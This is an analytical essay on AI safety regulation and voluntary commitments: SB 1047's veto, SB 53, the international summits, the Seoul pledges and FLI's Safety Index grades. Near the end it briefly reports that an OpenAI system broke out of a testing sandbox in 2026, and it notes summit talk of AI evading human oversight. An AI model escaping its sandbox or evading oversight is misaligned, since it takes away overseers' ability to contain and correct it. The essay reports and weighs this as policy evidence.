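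The concern about shared code was serious. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone can copy and modify it, and the developer can't shut down the copies. If the law might hold developers responsible for what strangers do, some will stop publishing, and startups and universities that rely on free models will suffer. Opponents could therefore present a bill aimed at the largest companies as a threat to small ones. Axios reports in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) that the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi thanked the governor for helping entrepreneurs and academics, "not big tech", to dominate.

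Some critics rejected the bill's premise. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had already argued, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, that AI was a general-purpose technology like electricity and that fears of catastrophe were "vastly overhyped". Anyone who agreed with him would see the bill as a burden with almost no benefit. Researchers at the University of California and Caltech also opposed the bill, so opposition extended beyond the industry.

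OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Musk backed it. Anthropic asked for changes, and Wiener made many of them in August. He dropped the plan for a state agency for frontier models and the threat of perjury charges, narrowed the shutdown requirement, and replaced "reasonable assurance" of safety with "reasonable care". He also limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

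SB 1047 is the clearest case of lobbying changing a proposed law, because Wiener openly amended the bill in response to industry advice. Marcus complained that the new version could be used mostly "after something really bad happens". But some of the changes answered real objections from open-source developers, and they won over one of the companies the bill would have regulated.

### Why did Newsom veto it?

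The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 and the Senate 30–9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). He also objected that the bill covered only the largest models when smaller ones could prove just as disruptive (Michigan Public, 2024).

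Anthony Aguirre (2024), FLI's executive director, blamed the industry in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, writing that the "furious lobbying" showed that companies wanted to be "accountable to no one". Tegmark did not write the statement, which came after the veto.

The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a more detailed account, based on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters. It names the investor Ron Conway, a Newsom ally who gave $200,000 to help him survive a 2021 recall election and who apparently lobbied against the bill. It also argues that nobody in the debate shared Newsom's stated worry, because opponents did not want small models regulated. This account makes it plausible that lobbying influenced Newsom, but its sources were on the losing side and do not show what he was thinking.

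Newsom's later conduct is better evidence. After vetoing SB 1047, he commissioned an expert report, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener.

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required before training | Required and published |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
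| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation for a first violation, 30% after that | $1 million per violation |

Both laws protect whistleblowers. For a model whose training computation cost $100 million, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as SB 1047, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. If Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 chiefly because it ignored small models, he would have had the same reason to veto SB 53. His request for better evidence fits his conduct better, since he signed SB 53 after the experts had reported. But Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* notes that their report largely supported the policies he had vetoed, though it did not seriously discuss liability, and SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's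 liability for catastrophic harm. Companies still pushed back against the weaker bill, though more quietly.

Lobbying therefore probably contributed to the veto, and the law that followed was easier for companies to accept. Tegmark's broader prediction that American regulation would come after Europe's was partly right, but the regulation came from a state rather than the federal government.

### The fight over state laws

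Opponents of state rules turned to Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have blocked states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Opposition was weaker than that margin implies, because an attempted compromise had collapsed and even the provision's main backer, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it. Still, such a heavy defeat suggests that the industry could not reliably block binding rules.

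That December, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to make some federal funding depend on states' compliance. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York had passed a similar law by then, though its governor insisted on amendments that brought it closer to California's. In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on independent AI auditors, which revived part of the bill he had vetoed. California has until 2028, though, to set the criteria for approving auditors.

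Another attempt to override state laws came from Anthropic, which had supported regulation. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would override some state laws and let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Tegmark's Senate proposal had put the burden of proof on the developer instead. After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

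Tegmark claimed that safety standards would come if politicians listened to voters. California provided a counterexample when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, even though Californians backed it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording the bill's supporters and opponents had agreed on. The midterm elections in November 2026 offered some support for the claim. According to an analysis in Transformer, the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, although AI seemed to decide few races. Transformer also judged that strong federal legislation had become much more likely, but any bill would still need Trump's signature.

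## Voluntary promises: the AI summits and FLI's grades of the companies

While legislators fought over binding rules, companies and governments also made promises that no law enforces. Tegmark wrote in April 2023 that the AI industry had shown it could not regulate itself. Companies have since made enough safety promises to test that claim, many of them at international summits, and FLI has graded companies' behavior four times.

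### Four summits

The summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Tegmark welcomed the plan for the first one beforehand, and FLI hoped that governments would agree on how severe the risks were, accept that the response had to be global, and support urgent intervention.

On 1 November, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a declaration (UK government, 2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and said their developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. The governments agreed on the risks, as FLI had wanted, but none promised to require anything of developers.

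A smaller group discussed testing the next day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies that supported closer work between governments and developers, and China is not among them. Nobody agreed to the pause on next-generation models that FLI's open letter had demanded seven months earlier, although participants discussed one in closed-door sessions, according to DW's *AI*.

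At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made much more detailed promises by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, such as a certain level of help to someone making a biological weapon. It also promised to explain how it planned to stay below these thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could bring the risk back below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. Companies were to publish all this before the next summit, but they could choose their own thresholds and faced no penalty for ignoring them.

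At the Seoul summit, governments signed a statement agreeing to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks, which they said could include AI that evades human oversight. China took part in the talks but didn't sign.

When Tegmark compared AI lobbying to the tobacco industry's, he also complained that the gravest risks were getting less attention at the Seoul summit, and said he had predicted that lobbying would have this effect. The organizers did put innovation and inclusion on the agenda alongside safety, but the summit's documents don't support his complaint. They deal with loss of control more concretely than the Bletchley Declaration does.

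The complaint fits the Paris summit of February 2025 much better. Tegmark had said beforehand that France had a chance to lead the world. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement that dealt mostly with access to AI, jobs and sustainability. It noted the earlier safety commitments but added none. The United States and Britain declined to sign, for almost opposite reasons. US Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation and said he had not come to talk about AI safety. The British government thought the statement dealt too little with national security and lacked practical detail on global governance.

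Three months later, after researchers from several countries had agreed in Singapore on priorities for safety research, Tegmark said that the gloom of Paris had gone and international collaboration was back. This was truer of researchers than of governments. In New Delhi in February 2026, 86 countries, this time including the United States, signed a declaration calling for secure and trustworthy AI, but they offered only voluntary initiatives. Security and trust was one of its seven themes. AI companies promised to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages, but these promises have little to do with danger thresholds.

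Judging by these texts, governments' attention to severe risks grew from Bletchley to Seoul and then shrank, while the number of signatories roughly tripled. A vague text is easier for many countries to sign. Lobbying may have contributed to the decline in attention, as Tegmark says, but host governments set the agendas, and both France and India wanted AI investment. Some safety work continued outside the declarations, including an international scientific report, chaired by Bengio, that governments commissioned at Bletchley.

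### What became of the Seoul promises

All six companies in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) had signed the Seoul commitments. By December 2024, two months before the deadline, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks, which set out a company's risk thresholds. Meta and xAI published theirs later. The sixth company, China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had not published one by the summer of 2026, and neither had France's Mistral, which had also signed in Seoul.

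According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), four companies that had published frameworks later weakened or dropped their pledges to pause at danger thresholds. Anthropic replaced a promise to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors did. OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Google DeepMind effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta also retreated from its pledge.

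Stuart Russell, who reviews companies for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), went further in the web edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), writing that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The changes described above leave companies free to do that in some circumstances, which is different from planning it.

Even so, none of the seven Seoul signatories in the 2026 Index had clearly kept the whole promise. Two had no framework and four had weakened theirs. The seventh, xAI, had thresholds that the Future of Life Institute considers "effectively non-binding", because no procedure links crossing one to a release decision.

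This is the best evidence in FLI's reports for Tegmark's claim, because anyone can check it by comparing versions of the companies' own documents. It also fits his remark in April 2023 that no player can pause alone. A company that stops while its rivals continue loses customers and may let a less careful company take the lead, so it can defend a conditional promise as more honest. But no company will stop if they all wait for their competitors to stop first.

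By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all expressed support for the option of a pause. They set much the same condition, which was that several leading companies, including American and Chinese ones, would have to stop together on terms that others could verify. None of the three defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

### How the Index works

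FLI launched the AI Safety Index in 2024 to show the public where companies stood on safety and, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) puts it, to create "reputational pressure" for higher standards. It grades companies in six domains:

- Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous abilities, including tests by outsiders.
- Current harms covers safety benchmarks, privacy and, since 2026, serious incidents and military use.
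- Safety frameworks covers the documents that companies promised in Seoul.
- Existential safety covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and accountability covers company structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information sharing covers openness about models, incidents and lobbying positions.

Each domain contains several indicators, such as whether a company offers rewards for finding safety flaws. FLI's staff collect public evidence on every indicator, add the companies' answers to a survey (35 questions in 2026), and send it all to outside reviewers. Each reviewer gives every company one letter grade per domain and decides how much weight each indicator deserves.

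FLI converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains and converts the result back to a letter. The published scores are consistent with rounding down, so a company needs 2.3 for a C+. OpenAI's fall from 2.31 to 2.28 therefore lowered its grade from a C+ to a C, though the difference in score is too small to mean much.

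Seven people reviewed the summer 2026 edition. Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sharon Li and Yi Zeng are academics who work on AI. Robert Trager studies AI governance at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Russell, Krueger, Maharaj and Revanur have served on all four panels.

The overall grades below come from FLI's own reports, including the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

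| | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
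| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |
| *Indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| *Reviewers* | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| *Companies answering the survey* | 2 of 6 | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

Six companies appear in every edition. Their average score rose from 1.25 to 1.57 and then to 1.74, before slipping to 1.63 in 2026.

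The companies' grades for existential safety were much worse than their overall grades and changed little. Anthropic got a D+ in 2024, a D in both 2025 editions and a D+ in 2026. Across the same four editions, Google DeepMind got D, D-, D and D, and OpenAI got D-, F, D and D+. Every other company got an F each time. Tegmark told Fortune (2025) that reviewers found the low grades "kind of jarring" because many of the companies were openly pursuing superintelligence.

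### How much the grades prove

FLI campaigns for regulation, and Tegmark invited the first panel. FLI says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and in its *AI Safety Index* (2024), Tegmark pointed to their decades of combined experience. But Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers share strong concerns about advanced AI. Revanur and Russell may have no financial stake in the grades, but they aren't neutral about regulation. Revanur's group co-sponsored SB 1047, and Russell signed FLI's statement on superintelligence.

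FLI keeps individual grades confidential so that reviewers can be candid. This also stops outsiders from seeing how far the reviewers agreed.

Two indicators are harder to defend. One records whether a company endorsed the October 2025 superintelligence statement, which was FLI's own campaign, and the other records whether it answered FLI's survey. Both are in the information sharing domain, and they make little difference at the top of the ranking. Even without that entire domain, Anthropic would have led in 2026 with about 2.5, ahead of OpenAI with about 2.2 and Google DeepMind with between 1.8 and 1.9.

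Comparisons over time are less reliable. The number of indicators fell from 42 to 33 after the first edition, so some of the improvement in 2025 may reflect the change in indicators. FLI says it now keeps them largely stable, and 35 of the 37 used in 2026 came from the previous edition. The two new ones probably don't explain that year's lower scores, because both fall under current harms, where four companies' grades rose and two fell. Two reviewers also left the panel and one joined, which could shift an average because the panel is so small.

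A company's grade can also rise while it abandons its most important promise. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- in the same edition in which a reviewer wrote that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers evidently gave a lot of weight to Anthropic's framework being more detailed than its competitors'.

The Index rewards disclosure, so a careful but secretive company may score worse than a careless one that publishes a lot. FLI acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice and can't verify what companies report. These limits matter most for Chinese companies. In July 2025 FLI cautioned that publishing safety policies is less common in Chinese corporate culture and that China already regulates advanced AI. It has since given reviewers a summary of Chinese law.

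Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes companies that publish their models, because customers can add their own safeguards to them. That may explain some of Mistral's low marks, but releasing open models did not prevent it from publishing the framework it had promised in Seoul.

In 2024 FLI lowered a company's transparency grade by one step if it did not answer the survey, arguing that this encouraged participation. Only xAI and Zhipu AI gave substantial answers that year, and OpenAI declined to take part. Tegmark told Axios in 2026 that more than half the companies now respond, which "shows that they care". But the share had fallen since the previous edition, from five of eight to five of nine, and xAI had stopped answering.

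In July 2025 Tegmark said that the findings revealed that self-regulation "simply isn't working" and that binding standards were "the only solution". The first statement is a fair reading of the grades, since well-informed critics who read the evidence found the companies' safety practices inadequate. The second needs other evidence, because FLI has no comparable group of companies under strict safety law, and so the grades can't show that regulation would produce better practices.

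The 2026 edition contains a little of that evidence. The Future of Life Institute reports that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, which suggests they respond to law. But having some AI law is clearly not enough to earn a good grade, since Mistral, based in the EU, came last, and the Chinese companies scored poorly despite their country's binding rules.

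Binding law also makes the newer grades a less direct test of self-regulation. In December 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) quoted Tegmark as saying that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants". California's SB 53 took effect a month later, so the companies graded in summer 2026 already had some legal duties.

### The promises of late 2026

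On 29 September 2026 AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

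FLI's reviewers found that almost no company had genuinely independent checks on its safety tests, a weakness that outside auditors would address. But the companies will choose their own auditors, a month before the minimum standards are due. Within a week of the signing, Gary Marcus called self-regulation and the White House's safety frameworks insufficient, according to Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

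Marcus already favored regulation, so Oren Etzioni's agreement with Tegmark is more telling. Etzioni, a computer scientist who used to run the Allen Institute for AI, debated Tegmark in a New York Post video that October. That summer, an OpenAI system had broken out of a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software. Etzioni (2026) recounts in *Etzioni on AI* that they disagreed about whether the AI had gone rogue or people had made a mistake, but both thought that self-regulation by companies will fail and that an AI system should have no more access than it needs. This supports Tegmark's view of self-regulation more than his call to halt AGI, because someone who blames human error may want ordinary security rules instead.

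Calls for outside limits also came from the industry. A joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, appeared in late 2026, and *AI race needs human judgment and restraint* (Dobie, 2026) described the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as "begging the government to put limits on them". Such appeals fit Tegmark's view that companies can't restrain themselves while they compete. But Marcus accuses OpenAI of lobbying to weaken the EU's AI Act while publicly favoring regulation. The companies' responses to a bill that would bind them will be better evidence of what they want than their public appeals.

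Britain wants to return to the concerns of Bletchley. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The UK Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain would pursue the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20. Agreement will be difficult because the United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, whereas Tegmark expected countries to set their own standards first and then agree on common rules.
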